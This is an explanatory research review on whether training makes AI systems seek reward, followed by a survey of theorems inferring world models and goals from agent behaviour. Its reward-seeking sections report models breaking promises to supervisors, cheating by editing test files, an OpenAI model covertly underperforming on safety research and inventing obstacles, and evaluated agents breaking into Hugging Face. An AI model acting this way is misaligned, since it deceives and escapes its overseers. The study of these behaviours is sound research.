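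For most comparisons, the researchers converted each rate to log-odds, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, and so does going from 98% to about 98.7%, though the second change looks tiny.

They used three features of Python code that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law, which served as a control because a model has little reason to care about that law when writing code. They retrained one model for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features and two directions, which gave 36 models per checkpoint. They did this for four checkpoints of an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, and tested the retrained models on 14 coding evaluations.

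On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party the researchers set against the grader. The gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. Those gaps should have grown too if later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents, or more obedient to any authority they had read about. The grader's gap grew clearly on short Python problems and on a task about breaking promises. The growth was smaller and less certain on the other two main evaluations, and the researchers don't know why.

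A follow-up experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the coding task without that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
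|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early checkpoint and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a log, also showed a small gap early and a large one late.

The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the 87% is not evidence that they made it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promises, even though its documents described the leadership as preferring completion. The documents also described situations much like the one in the test, so the model had less to infer than in the coding-style experiments.

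To check the method on models with known motives, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, the users and the leadership. On short Python problems the method identified the right party every time. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, because the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well. That is plausible, but the check still partly failed on the motive most like the one developers want.

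Redwood Research, an AI safety group, provided a more independent check with two models that it had trained on coding tasks and that had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On one of the style features, the average grader gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had already reported that the Kimi version developed a weaker tendency to cheat. The documents did not mention the cheats, so the training that led the models to cheat had also made them more responsive to graders in general.

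Even if the gap is an accurate measure, it doesn't distinguish all the motives in the causal graph. A model may satisfy its grader as an end in itself or to protect a later goal, and Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both. Their *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists the question of whether a reward-seeking model is harder to align, and says the strongest case for expecting trouble concerns a model that pleases its overseers now to achieve something else later. The results could also come from a narrow habit of thinking about the grader whenever a task looks like a coding exercise. The researchers therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a certain kind of input, not of the model as a whole.

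### The attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3

The trend over training comes from one run of one model family. In December 2026 the blogger vigji tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3 and did not find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check, such as a unit test, determines the reward.

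The method itself may have failed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, and even then models sometimes recited a planted fact when asked but ignored it while coding. They warned that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the set-up is poor. Training a copy of Olmo to please its grader would test whether the method can detect that motive.

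The training may also have differed in important ways. OpenAI probably used more reinforcement learning and more varied tasks to train o3 than Olmo's developers used to train Olmo, and both should favour a general strategy such as satisfying the grader. Before RLVR, Olmo's developers also trained it on human-style examples and then on preferences between answers, which could have left it with stronger competing motives than the o3 checkpoints had. One reader of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the team's summary of its study, suggested that good safety training might reduce the effect, but pointed out that gpt-oss-120b still leaned towards the grader after safety training.

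RLVR did make the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model remark more often that someone might be testing it, according to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*. The rate was about 1% in pretraining, rose when the model trained on examples, fell sharply when it trained on preferences, and rose again during RLVR. About three further weeks of RLVR roughly doubled it. This doesn't contradict vigji's result, because a model can notice that it is being tested without trying to please the evaluator. But it does count against the idea that Olmo's reinforcement learning was too slight to affect how the model treats tests.

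Reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, and in one large run it very probably did, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models and may sometimes be zero. This evidence supports a weaker claim than the one Meinke made two days after vigji's post, that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking.

### Covert underperformance

Meinke illustrates the danger with an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation was scored. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded breaking into Hugging Face, so the agents must have generalized from a broader pursuit of reward.

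A finding from November does not fit that account well. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. A system that cared only about reward would have tried to complete the missing items however the work was described.

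The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which included tasks such as teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

A mixture of motives could produce this pattern. If the model is reluctant to do certain work, and a poor attempt earns some reward while a refusal earns none, training will favour poor attempts over refusals. It would favour good attempts even more, so this explains why the reluctance stays hidden better than why the gap grew. The gap could also have grown through hitchhiking, if whatever made the model better at its other tasks also made it more inclined to act on its doubts.

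The pure reward-seeking account could still be correct if the model wrongly believes that its grader disapproves of this kind of research. Researchers could test this with Højmark and colleagues' method, by teaching two copies of Astra opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards safety research and checking whether the copy that expects a reward for it still leaves the items undone.

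## Theorems that infer a world model from performance

Systems with different motives can earn the same reward, so a high score is weak evidence of a system's motives. It can be much better evidence of what the system knows. Most strict selection theorems concern this knowledge. They bear on the third premise of the selection argument because they rule out every substitute that lacks the knowledge. They do not show that training can produce a system that performs well enough for them to apply.

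The earliest results assume perfect performance and infer very little from it. Later ones make do with imperfect performance and infer much more.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, tried to prove that anything that controls a system successfully has to model it. They thought this would reassure engineers who model airports before trying to manage them, and would tell neuroscientists what a brain must do.

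In their set-up, a system is in one of several states, each with a fixed probability. The regulator responds with an action, and the state and the action together determine an outcome. The best regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how spread out their probabilities are. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of one bit, a 75–25 split has about 0.81 bits, and an outcome that is certain has zero.

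In each state, all the actions the best regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. If two of them led to different outcomes, moving probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the split more uneven and lower the entropy, so the regulator would not be the best. It can therefore drop all but one action in each state without changing any outcome, which gives the simplest version of the best regulator. This regulator's action is a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call that a model of the system.

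The theorem's definition of a model includes constant functions. Suppose the hospital robot has to keep a fire door in a steady position, and one button shuts the door whether it was open or not. If the robot presses the button every time, the outcome is certain and has zero entropy. The robot then counts as a model of the door, although it needs no information about the door. Low entropy is also a strange standard of success, since a heating system that always keeps the ward at the same freezing temperature meets it.

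Conant and Ashby pointed out that some equally successful regulators are not models, and dismissed these as "unnecessarily complex". Researchers in artificial life have since built many systems that do their tasks with no apparent model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) recovers something like the original idea by bringing in an observer, who can always interpret an agent that performs a regulation task as having a model. Because this interpretation is always available, it does not reveal what is inside the agent. The coherence theorems have the same weakness, since they show only that an agent behaves as if it had a utility function.

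### Wentworth's repair

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth objected that the 1970 proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a regulator that copied the state as its output would count as a model. He changed the set-up so that information arrives in two batches and the regulator has to carry something over from the first to the second.

Suppose the robot receives a maintenance report at night and can work out from it the probability that the west corridor will be blocked the next day. Its memory is limited, so it keeps only a short note. In the morning a nurse gives it a job, and the job determines how bad a blocked corridor would be compared with a detour. If every job made the detour worthwhile once the chance of a blockage passed 50%, the note would only need to record whether the probability was above 50%. A report that implied 20% and one that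 implied 30% could lead to the same note.

But in some jobs the detour may become worthwhile at 25%. A robot with the same note for 20% and 30% would then choose wrongly in one of the two cases. If the jobs vary so much that any two probabilities call for different choices in at least one job, the best robot must write a different note for each probability. Since it also keeps as little as possible, it writes the same note for any two reports that imply the same probability. The notes therefore match the probabilities one to one, though the robot could write them in any code.

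Wentworth proves this for any system, with the note matching the posterior distribution, the probabilities that the regulator should assign to the system's states given the first batch of information. The proof requires that the regulator make optimal decisions and store as little as it can, that information arrive at different times, and that the later information be able to pose enough different problems. Without the storage condition, the robot could keep the whole report, which would still allow the probability to be recovered but would hardly count as a model. Trained systems are unlikely to meet the condition of optimal decisions.

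### The internal model principle

In 1976, the control engineers Francis and Wonham published a proof of a related result, the internal model principle for linear systems. It concerns a controller that must keep some quantity on target despite disturbances, even when certain parameters of the system change slightly. They proved that such a controller must use feedback from that quantity, and that the feedback path must contain a copy of the dynamics of the disturbances and of the target signal.

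The standard example is a steady disturbance, such as the constant pull of gravity when the robot has to climb a ramp at one metre per second. If its controller sets the extra motor power in proportion to the error in speed, the robot can never quite reach its target, because zero error would mean zero extra power. A controller that also keeps a running total of past errors can reach it. Once the error is zero, the total stops changing and keeps supplying the power needed for the ramp. The total copies the disturbance in the sense that both stay constant without any input. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls rhythmically, the controller would need a part that oscillates at the same frequency.

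Wonham (2018) states the principle for a very general class of systems, linear or not. Perfect regulation by error feedback implies an internal model, and perfect regulation that survives changes in the parameters implies both the feedback and the model. *The internal model principle*, an explanatory post, grew out of the question of whether the principle is a selection theorem. It has the right form, since it infers a structure from performance, but it requires perfect performance, and the structure is a copy of signals that come from outside. A running total of speed errors contains no information about what would happen if the robot took the lift instead, so it is not the kind of world model that ideal-agent arguments need.

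### Adapting to a changed environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt also start from an agent that copes with change, but they allow it to be imperfect. They prove that any agent with low regret across a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data.

Suppose a warning light in a corridor tends to be on when the corridor is crowded. The robot can use the light to avoid crowds without knowing whether crowds trigger the light or the light attracts curious people. Then an engineer tells the robot that the light is stuck on. If crowds trigger the light, it no longer indicates a crowd, so the robot should rely on how crowded the corridor usually is. If the light attracts people, the robot should expect a crowd. If a robot chooses well in this case and many others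 like it, its choices reveal which way the causation runs.

Researchers already knew that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after such a change. Richens and Everitt proved the converse, that good policies are enough to derive the causal model, and that the derived model is exact if the policies are optimal.

The theorem does not cover an agent that copes only with a few familiar changes. It also assumes that someone tells the agent what has changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops this assumption and considers an agent that sees only its own history. Whatever this agent knows about its environment must be in its memory, so the paper's theorem is about how the agent turns a history into a memory.

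### How either-or goals reveal probabilities

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines what an agent must know if it has to pursue many different goals in one unchanging environment. People use the term "world model" for everything from video generators to learned simulators, as Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, but Richens and colleagues define it precisely. Their world model is an estimate, with bounded error, of the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, for every combination of the three.

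They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to reach every state from every other state.

A sub-goal is a condition that has to hold now, at the next step or eventually. A goal of depth n is a sequence of n sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. A goal can also include alternatives, as in the paper's example of a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine, which takes a sequence of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault.

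A goal-conditioned agent receives such a goal as an input. If its failure rate is δ, its chance of success on every goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, if the best agent would repair the machine or find the engineer 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must do so at least 72% of the time. The agent can have any design, and it need not have consistent preferences or maximize anything.

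The proof is a procedure for extracting the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an investigator wants to know how often the lift comes within a minute when the delivery robot presses the call button in the lobby. The investigator gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- flash a green lamp now, then press the button ten times and have the lift come at most k times;
- flash a blue lamp now, then press the button ten times and have the lift come more than k times.

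Flashing the lamp commits the robot to one alternative. After that, it can improve its chances only by continuing to go back to the lobby, so a good robot flashes the lamp for whichever alternative is more likely. If the lift comes 70% of the time, the chances are as follows.

| k | Lift comes at most k times | Lift comes more than k times |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
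| 8 | 85% | 15% |

The investigator repeats the question with increasing values of k. The best robot flashes blue up to k = 6 and green from k = 7, and dividing the switching point by the number of presses gives 7/10. Ten presses give only a rough estimate, because the robot would switch at the same k if the lift came 73% of the time.

A less reliable robot may switch slightly too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.5, it can choose the less likely alternative only if that alternative is at least half as likely as the other. It can therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate falls between 0.6 and 0.8.

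The lamp is one sub-goal and each press adds two more, the press itself and its result. N presses therefore make a goal of depth 2N + 1. Writing p for the true probability and p̂ for the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a lift comes half the time and a robot always does as well as possible, then p = 0.5 and δ = 0, and the bound becomes √(0.5/(n − 1)). At depth 51, or 25 presses, it is √0.01 = 0.10. At depth 201, or 100 presses, it is √0.0025 = 0.05, so four times as many presses halve the error bound.

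Greater depth can make up for lower reliability. A robot that succeeds a quarter as often as the best one at depth 201 has the same error bound, 0.10, as a perfect robot at depth 51. For agents with a very low failure rate, the true error is smaller than the formula suggests. Richens and colleagues show that it shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. If the lift jams on one press in a hundred, the bound at depth 201 is about 0.01, as large as the probability itself. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could then bet on no jams in 100 presses, which has a 37% chance, rather than on at least one, which has a 63% chance. If the lift jammed on only one press in 200, even a perfect robot would bet on no jams, and the investigator would estimate the chance of a jam as zero. A rare event may matter most for safety, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that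 even a very capable agent knows about it.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free route to general agents, meaning that an agent cannot be trained to handle varied long tasks without learning how its environment works. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains this information, not that the agent plans with it. And since the investigator supplies every goal, finding a model this way does not show that the agent has goals of its own.

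The agent also needs less knowledge here than it does to cope with a changed environment. To pursue any goal in the hospital as it stands, the robot has to know how likely the light and the crowd are to appear together after each action, but it doesn't need to know which of the two causes the other.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The error bound is useless at depth 1. That might be a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues proved a separate theorem about myopic agents, whose goals concern only the next state. It shows that even an optimal myopic agent reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability.

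Suppose the robot turns left whenever it has to be in the pharmacy at the next step. Turning left may succeed 90% of the time and turning right 10%, or the figures may be 3% and 2%, or they may be equal. The proof uses the last case. In an environment where every action has the same effect, every policy is optimal for one-step goals, whatever the probabilities are. So knowing the policy never lets us rule out any value for any single probability.

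A myopic agent may have a world model, but it can perform perfectly without one if it knows which action is best for each target. The theorem's main lesson for the selection argument is that the need for a model depends on the kind of task. Rewarding a system on goals with many steps can force it to learn how likely the results of its actions are, but rewarding it for the immediate result of each action does not.

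However, depth counts sub-goals, not time. The goals have no deadline, so the robot may take a minute or a year to get back to the lobby. An agent can therefore be competent at depth 201 without caring about the distant future.

### The 20-state experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible results. They let agents learn from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, training ten agents for each amount of experience. Then they used a simplified version of their procedure, which sees only the agent's choices, to recover the transition probabilities. The average errors for some of these agents were:

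| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduced the error much more when the agent had more experience. With 500 steps of experience, going from depth 10 to depth 200 barely reduced it, presumably because the agent had learned little more that deeper goals could reveal.

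At every depth, all of these agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem's bound gave no guarantee. The procedure still recovered the probabilities fairly well, and the average error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

This is good evidence that the procedure works on imperfect agents, but weak evidence that ordinary training produces world models, because the researchers built the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, although the procedure had no access to that model. A better test of whether ordinary training produces world models would apply the procedure to agents trained without an explicit one.

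*World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent falls short on the goals in question, its policy alone doesn't settle every transition probability, because one can construct a different model of the environment in which the same policy would count as competent. If the delivery robot wrongly treats the lift as 90% reliable, for example, it will switch lamps too late and the investigator will infer 90%. Richens and colleagues use the same procedure to recover the agent's own model, true or false, by assuming that the agent is competent by that model's standards. *World Models in Pieces* also argues that general agents are usually near-optimal only at critical points, such as a doorway that many routes share, and it seeks guarantees there instead of everywhere.

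### Average regret and random choices

Real agents often act partly at random and do badly on some tasks. Aran Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* allows for both by limiting the agent's average regret over a set of either-or goals rather than its regret on the worst one.

The argument turns each goal into a bet with two sides. Let m be the margin, meaning how far the better side's chance of winning is above one half, and let w be the probability that the agent picks the worse side. Then the agent's regret on that bet is

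w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

If the better side wins 80% of the time, the margin is 0.3 and the regret is 0.75w, where w is the fraction of the time the agent picks the worse side. An agent that picks the worse side a fifth of the time wins 68% of the time instead of 80%, so its regret is 0.15. If its average regret on such bets is at most 0.03, it picks the worse side at most 4% of the time. On a bet with even chances the regret is always zero, so we learn nothing from the agent's choice.

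Nayebi adds this up over all transitions to bound the average error of the recovered probabilities. With 100 attempts per goal and an average regret of 0.03, the bound is about 0.20, plus a remainder of order 1/100. This is much looser than the 0.05 that Richens and colleagues guarantee for a perfect agent. Because the bound is an average, it also allows large errors on individual transitions. The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and result, so an agent with an average error of 0.01 could be completely wrong about 20 of them.

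*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) keeps the worst-case failure rate but requires it to be below one half. An agent that picks a lamp by tossing a coin wins half the time whatever the lift does. Even the best agent wins at most every time, so the coin-tosser's failure rate relative to it is never above one half. The coin-tosser's choices carry no information, so a theorem based on such goals has to exclude it. Below one half, an agent that randomizes still needs a world model. Randomness also reduces precision here, because the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n but with larger constants than for an agent that never acts at random.

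### Goals with two alternatives

A lamp goal with 25 presses has about 34 million sequences, though it looks simple, because each possible order of arrivals and non-arrivals counts as a separate sequence. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two sequences are enough.

Suppose the lift comes 30% of the time. The robot succeeds if it flashes green and the lift comes on the next press, or if it flashes blue and the lift fails to come on each of the next three. The chance of three failures in a row is 0.7³, or about 34%, so a perfect robot flashes blue. If blue requires four failures in a row, the chance of that is 24%, so the robot flashes green. From these two choices, the investigator can work out that the probability of the lift coming is between about 0.28 and 0.32. Comparing longer runs of successes and failures narrows the range further.

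The error of this method is of order (log n)/n, which shrinks faster than the general bound of Richens and colleagues. Their 20-state experiment had already used goals of this kind, but without as strong a guarantee. The agent now has to be good at far fewer and simpler goals, so the premise is easier to satisfy. The number of goals the proof uses for each transition grows only in proportion to n.

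### Hidden states and memory

Nayebi and Cifuentes both extend the theorem to agents that cannot see the full state of their environment, but they reach different conclusions about what such agents must know. Cifuentes shows that the same guarantee still holds, which is surprising because it covers environments where every state looks the same and the agent can never tell where it is.

Cifuentes explains that the result depends on how the goals are stated. The goals refer to the true states, so a robot can achieve one without noticing. They also have no deadline, so a robot that can't see anything does as well as possible by moving at random until it has pressed the button often enough. The only decision that needs knowledge is which lamp to flash at the start. Adding a penalty for slowness could make the theorem false. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, a robot in a world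 where everything looks alike could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

Nayebi states the bets in terms of observations instead. In each test, the agent bets for or against an event that it might observe as a result of a series of actions. Low regret here requires the ability to predict observations, which may not reveal the underlying states.

This version leads to a theorem about memory. Suppose the third and fourth floors of the hospital look identical from the lift. Turning left leads to the pharmacy sign 80% of the time on the third floor, but only 20% of the time on the fourth. A robot that doesn't remember which floor it chose has to bet the same way on both. However it mixes its bets, its probabilities of being wrong on the two floors add up to 1, so it is wrong half the time on average. A wrong bet has a regret of 0.75, so its average regret across the two floors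 is 0.375. If cases like this make up a tenth of the evaluation, a robot that forgets the floor has an average regret of at least 0.0375. A robot with less regret than that must remember the floor in some form.

Nayebi extends the argument to rules that change over time. If the same bet is good by day and bad by night, and the robot's latest observation doesn't show whether it is day or night, the robot needs a memory that keeps track of this to achieve low regret.

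Simple bets show only whether a probability is above or below one half. Nayebi constructs two environments where the probabilities at a certain point differ but every optimal bet there is the same in both. To find the actual probabilities, an investigator has to offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance. With ten lotteries and zero regret, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. With an average regret of 0.03, the limit rises to 0.25, so the method is very sensitive to small failures.

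### What the tasks never test

The structure that Nayebi's theorems establish depends on the tasks. Nayebi writes that no such theorem can force an agent to distinguish internal states "that are never tested by the ..."

The investigator chose the lamp goals to distinguish a lift that comes 70% of the time from one that comes 80% of the time. A delivery robot is trained on different tasks. If waiting for the lift is the better choice whenever it comes more than half the time, a robot that estimates 70% and one that estimates 80% will make the same deliveries and earn the same reward. Training will not favour either estimate unless some deliveries depend on the difference. Urgent parcels might, for example, make the stairs better whenever the lift comes less than 75% of the time. And if no delivery uses the basement, a robot can have a perfect record without knowing what is there.

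## Whether a world model is evidence of goals

A delivery robot that knows how often the lift comes can use that knowledge to deliver every parcel on time or to make them all late. Ideal-agent arguments assume an agent that pursues particular goals. The theorems about world models therefore support those arguments only if an agent that knows how its environment works also tends to have goals of its own.

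### Policy, goal and world model

Suppose the lift gets a robot upstairs within a minute 70% of the time, and the stairs 60%. In planning, someone who knows these figures and the robot's goal of being upstairs within a minute works out that it should take the lift. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer knows the figures, sees the robot take the lift and works out what goal would make that a good choice. The procedure of Richens and colleagues covers the remaining case, in which the observer knows the goal, sees the choice and infers that the lift is more likely to get the robot upstairs in time.

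| Procedure | Starts from | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | World model and goal | Policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | World model and policy | Goal |
| World-model recovery | Policy and goal | World model |

No row in the table shows that a world model alone implies a goal. The theorem can't show this either, because it takes the goal as given. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with an accurate world model can in principle work out a good policy for any well-defined objective. Having such a model therefore doesn't indicate which objective the agent has.

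Unlike a goal-conditioned agent, an agent with a goal of its own keeps pursuing that goal when the instruction changes. If the robot goes to the pharmacy or the laundry when told to, and detours past the charger each time, the instructions explain its destinations but not the detours.

Doing well on the theorem's goals doesn't rule out such detours. With no deadline, a robot could visit the charger a thousand times between two presses of the lift button and still count as perfect. But doing well doesn't make detours likely either, because when training gives a new goal with every prompt, a system that adopts each prompt's goal can score as well as one that has its own goal and obeys prompts to further it. So the third premise of the selection argument, that no substitute needing fewer resources does as well, is much weaker for goals than for knowledge.

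### Planning in a Sokoban agent

The theorem leaves open whether an agent plans with its world model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that training can produce planning as well as knowledge. It studies a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The agent was model-free, meaning its design had no separate component for predicting what would happen next.

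Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the results. To look for plans, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the puzzle grid, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it. Probes trained on the network's activity did far better than probes trained on the puzzle itself, so the network had computed information about its own future moves.

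The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the grid. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and sometimes the network dropped a route that wouldn't work and found a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was still improving its plan.

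A network could represent such routes without using them, so the researchers tested whether changing the representations changed what the agent did. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity so that it represented the long route as the one to take and the short one as unused. Depending on which layer they changed, the agent walked the long way and solved the level in 90% to 99% of attempts, compared with 28% to 34% after random changes of similar size. Getting it to push a box the long way worked less often, in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% after random changes.

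This experiment is strong evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce planning. The agent also has a goal in a modest sense. Nobody has to tell it at the start of each puzzle to put boxes on targets, because its training always rewarded that. But the probes could find plans only for the current puzzle, so the experiment isn't evidence about whether the agent has aims beyond it. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in a different kind of network, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

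### Soares on long tasks

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, gives a more general reason to expect goals in capable systems. When people noticed that language models didn't seem to want very much, he replied that the models were also bad at long projects, and that these were more or less the same fact. He argues that long real-world projects go wrong in ways nobody can foresee, so a system that finishes them has to keep finding new ways back to the same target.

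A system wants an outcome in what Soares calls "the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. In this sense, a chess engine that wins however its opponent plays already wants checkmate to some degree.

He added, with less argument, that the target need not be the one that training rewarded. Early humans pursued things like food, warmth and admiration, but an observer might have concluded that they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. The difference became obvious once people invented contraception. A capable system with a similarly mixed set of aims would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

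One of the first replies objected that a system can be good at answering "which action would produce the most X?" without wanting X, since it might be just as good at answering the question about Y. Someone could still complete a project by asking the system again after every setback. The person and the system together would keep pursuing X, but they would stop if the person began asking about Y instead. Many language-model agents work roughly like this, because the user's request stays in the text that the model reads at each step.

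Soares's defenders answered that a system that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want still wants something, and that he had claimed no more than that. This makes his first claim easier to accept but less useful to ideal-agent arguments, which depend on whether a goal survives a new instruction. Success on long tasks is good evidence that a system persists within a task, but where its goal came from is a separate question. Soares's second claim does concern the goal's origin, and it rests mainly on the comparison with human evolution.

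### Why behaviour does not settle the goal

Soares's definition relies on behaviour, and any behaviour fits some goal. The agent that does nothing is one case of a general construction in Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any policy at all. For every history h and action a, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

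A policy maximizes a utility function that gives 1 at every step for acting as that policy does and less for acting differently. So a robot that constantly twitches maximizes a utility function, as does one that always picks the action whose name comes first in the alphabet. Nobody can exploit the twitching robot through inconsistent preferences, because it has no obvious preferences.

Shah also describes an agent that predicts the future accurately but whose predictions have no effect on what it does. Such an agent has a world model but pursues no goals. He agrees that nobody would build one.

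Inverse reinforcement learning has trouble identifying even ordinary goals. A robot that takes the lift may be trying to get upstairs quickly, or it may be trying to ride in lifts. As long as the lift is faster than the stairs, both goals lead to the same action, so an observer can't tell them apart until the stairs are faster. Richens and colleagues note that fully determining an agent's goal requires knowing its best policy in several environments, just as fully determining its world model requires knowing its best policy for several goals.

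Observing an agent in several environments is enough to infer its goals only under strong assumptions, which Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) list in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The environment must be fully observable, the agent must maximize utility perfectly, including in new environments, and the observer must be able to design those environments. Arghal and colleagues think these conditions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

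The observer also needs to know what the agent believes. Suppose the lift is so unreliable today that the stairs are faster, but the robot still expects the lift to come 90% of the time and so takes it. An observer who assumes the robot knows the true figures will conclude that it likes lifts. With the robot's own estimate, the observer can see that it is hurrying and is wrong about the lift.

A world model is indirect evidence about goals. It makes an agent's choices easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that the agent has goals. An investigator could recover the model by giving the agent goals, then withdraw those goals and see what the agent does.

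### Measuring goal-directedness

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that his argument is sound but says it overlooks that a system's behaviour will look goal-directed if it is *useful* to model the system as a utility maximizer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly argued that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a numerical measure based on this idea.

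They start with a candidate goal and work out how a system would behave if it pursued that goal with a given level of competence and were otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, the predicted probability of action a is

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(a′)),

where U(a) is the expected utility of the action, the sum runs over all available actions, and β stands for competence. At β = 0 the system acts at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best action. The method uses the β that best predicts what the system really does. With k available actions, the score is the average of ln P(a) over the system's actual choices, minus ln(1/k), which is what a blind guess would get.

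Suppose a thermostat decides each minute whether the heater is on or off, and the candidate goal is to move the room towards 20 degrees. If it chooses the right setting 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that setting a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of its choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for a blind guess. The score is the difference, 0.19 per decision. A thermostat that is always right scores 0.69, and one that switches at random scores 0.

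A chess program that has 30 legal moves in each position and always finds the single best one for winning scores ln 30, or 3.4, per move, and 136 over a game of 40 moves. The reliable thermostat reaches the same total in about three and a quarter hours. The score measures how much evidence there is that a system isn't acting at random, and a simple device can accumulate a lot of that evidence over time. It doesn't measure foresight or the ability to cope with surprises. A program that always found the worst move would also score 136 for the goal of winning, although MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could give such scores a minus sign.

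When nobody knows the goal, the method takes the highest score over a set of possible goals. If the set includes goals about the system's own actions, every system that never acts at random gets the maximum score, as Shah's construction would suggest. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals about things other than the system's actions, such as the temperature of the room. A robot whose twitching changes nothing in the room then scores zero. But someone has to decide which things the goals can be about, and a system with a definite goal may seem aimless if they choose the wrong ones.

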